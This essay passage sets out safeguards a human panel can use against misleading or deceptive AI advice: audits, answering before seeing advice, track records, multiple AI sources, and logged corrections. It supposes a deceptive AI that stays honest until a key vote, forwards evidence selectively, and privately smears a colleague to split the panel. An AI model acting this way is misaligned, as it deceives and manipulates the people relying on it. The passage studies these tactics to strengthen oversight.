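Auditing every chain would take too long, but occasional checks may help a lot. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) treats people and language models as equal members of a network in which claims can become false and their authors can correct them. In this model, the network settles at a modest error rate, and even a small chance of outside review for each false claim moves it towards the truth. As a simplified illustration, suppose 2% of true claims become false each round and authors correct 8% of false ones. In the long run, a fifth of the claims are false. If reviewers correct another 10% of the false claims each round, the false share falls to a tenth.

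These figures assume that reviewers are equally likely to catch any false claim. A deceptive source would concentrate on the claims reviewers were least likely to catch, so the benefit against it would be smaller.

### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

Members can also write down what they think before they read the AI's briefing or hear from one another. This is meant to stop the AI from shaping how everyone first sees the question.

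Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied trainee teachers in China who read descriptions of classroom problems and chose a plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible mistake. When the advice was misleading, trainees who had answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of getting both parts right and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice completely.

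When the advice was good, the trainees who had answered first did slightly worse, with 18% lower odds of success. Chance could explain the difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real drop, and the data are compatible with one of up to 40%. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up, even for a better one.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit with a different task. People in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. They were more accurate on the third case if they had judged it before seeing the AI's assessment.

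Many real systems work in the opposite order. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which the Catalan prison service uses to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Officials see its rating first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

Whether the rule is worth having depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the experiment with trainee teachers, the AI's advice was wrong half the time, and few people would keep using an AI that unreliable. If an AI is nearly always right, the rule's small loss when the advice is good could outweigh its protection when the advice is bad, unless the rare mistakes are the ones that matter most, as a deceptive source would ensure.

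Early answers also show a group what the AI changed. If eight of the ten clinicians favoured B before the briefing and three did afterwards, the panel has a good reason to look at the briefing again. Early answers help the manager less, because she has no patients of her own and her first judgement may just repeat something the AI told her last month.

### Judging sources by their record

O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrust shows how a group can split if its members trust only those who agree with them. A track record is a better guide than agreement. *Wiser together toward a theory of epistemic reputation* treats reputation as second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how much to believe someone rather than about the claim itself.

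It works best against a source that lies all the time. *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) simulates an agent that is never honest but tries to convince everyone that it is. Its lies often give it away. An AI that tells the truth until an important question comes up doesn't have that problem.

Suppose the panel thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI is a deceiver that answers exactly as an honest system would until the vote on treatment B. Any series of answers before the vote is then equally probable whether the AI is honest or not, so by Bayes' rule, a thousand correct answers leave the chance of deception at 10%. They show that the AI is competent, which the panel may mistake for evidence that it is honest. In the trivia experiment, the students' trust fell only after the AI had done significant harm. Abedini and colleagues' attacker did best when it passed an early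 test and then started lying.

Continued checks help only if the source lies often enough to be caught. If the panel checks a random fifth of the AI's answers, a source that lies on one question has an 80% chance of going undetected. Checking the most important answers would be better, but usually nobody can check those yet.

A selective AI can also keep a perfect record for accuracy, because everything it forwards is true. The panel would have to score it on what it leaves out. The panel could ask the AI to summarise the evidence on an old treatment that has a complete register of trials, then count the trials missing from the summary. Even then, the AI might report fully on old treatments but selectively on treatment B.

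### Using several AI sources

Additional AI systems can help if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three systems misleads the panel on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on one question in a thousand. But if half of each system's errors come from a shared source, such as training data or planted web pages, all three will be wrong on about one question in twenty.

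AI systems from different companies may not be independent. After the Chinese broadcast about the invented wristband, several companies' chatbots recommended it because they had all found the same articles. A panel can get some idea of the overlap by asking each system questions with known answers and checking whether the systems get the same ones wrong. It can also check whether they cite the same pages.

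Two sources that want opposite things may be more useful than two that both try to be neutral. Suppose that, in the example of the 20 studies, a second AI wants the manager to choose B. It forwards the ten or so studies with more successes than failures, while the first AI forwards the five with more failures. The remaining five are ties, which wouldn't change her mind. Although neither source was honest with her, she has now seen all the evidence that matters, and even taken at face value it favors B by about 60 to 1.

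This works only if both can find all the studies and send as many as they like. If each may send just one, they act together like the "fair" journalist, whose reports barely change a listener's beliefs. It also fails if one operator controls both systems, since the second could deliberately argue badly for B. If the sources can invent studies, she will receive fabrications from both sides.

### Correcting everyone who received the claim

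When a group catches a false report, it has to tell the people who believed it. Scientific retractions show that this can fail badly. In *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor describe the case of Scott Reuben, an American anaesthesiologist who invented data on pain after orthopaedic surgery. Journals retracted 21 of his articles. In 2014, about half were still cited regularly, and only a quarter of the citing articles clearly said that the work had been retracted.

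Their model explains this without assuming that anybody resists the correction. In each round two neighbours meet. Someone with the false belief always passes it to someone who hasn't heard it. Someone who knows about the retraction passes it on only to a person who holds the false belief, since nobody else has much reason to care. Everyone who was misled eventually hears about the retraction if people keep discussing the subject forever, but some never do if people lose interest.

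In this model, a retraction can work better if it comes later, because more people have heard the false claim and want to know that it was wrong. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) tested a related prediction by comparing each of 5,256 retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more citations afterwards, and their retractions got more attention. The pattern was weaker in relative terms and didn't hold for papers that had never been cited. Citations are also only a rough guide to what people believe.

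If a group's AI talks to each member privately, a correction to a false claim may never come up in conversation, because a claim that only one clinician has heard is of little interest to the others. Waiting for the claim to become better known is risky because the panel might vote first. The panel needs a log of what the AI told each person, and somebody has to send the correction to everyone listed in it. When Yu and colleagues did this with language models, acceptance of false claims was far lower than without a correction, but more groups ended up divided.

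LaCroix and colleagues also found that retractions work best when they come from the original source. A deceptive AI won't retract its claims voluntarily, but whoever runs the system could send a correction to the same people through the same channel.

A correction also has to undo what people did because of the claim. If the clinicians stopped using B, telling them that the report was false may bring their credences back above .5, in which case they will start testing B again. If they have since read other reports that relied on the false one, they will need to discard those too, which is much easier if the group has kept track of where each report's evidence came from.

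### What the rules cost

Most of these rules take time. A pooled study has to wait for the slowest hospital, and meanwhile patients keep getting the worse treatment. Writing down ten judgements before each meeting might take only a few minutes, but tracing every claim to its data could take days. It seems sensible to save the time-consuming checks for decisions that are hard to reverse.

These rules can also exclude people who know something useful. A nurse who has noticed that B seems to make older patients dizzy may have no study to cite, and a new colleague has no track record. If the panel ignores everyone who can't produce a document or a score, it loses evidence that would have been hard for a deceptive AI to fake.

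General suspicion can do as much damage as deception. In Gao's model, honest senders with little data suffer because receivers can't tell them from senders who have hidden data. The same can happen on the panel. Suppose only five trials of B exist, all unfavourable, and a colleague reports them honestly. Those trials count 21 to 1 against B, but a clinician who wrongly believes that 15 others are missing will read them as 19 to 1 for B.

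An AI could cause this mistake by falsely telling half of the panel, in private, that the colleague is hiding 15 studies, and saying nothing to the rest. If everyone started undecided, half would move to .95 and half to .05 after reading the same five honest reports. With a public register, the clinicians could settle the matter in minutes by counting the studies themselves, without having to decide whether they trusted their colleague.
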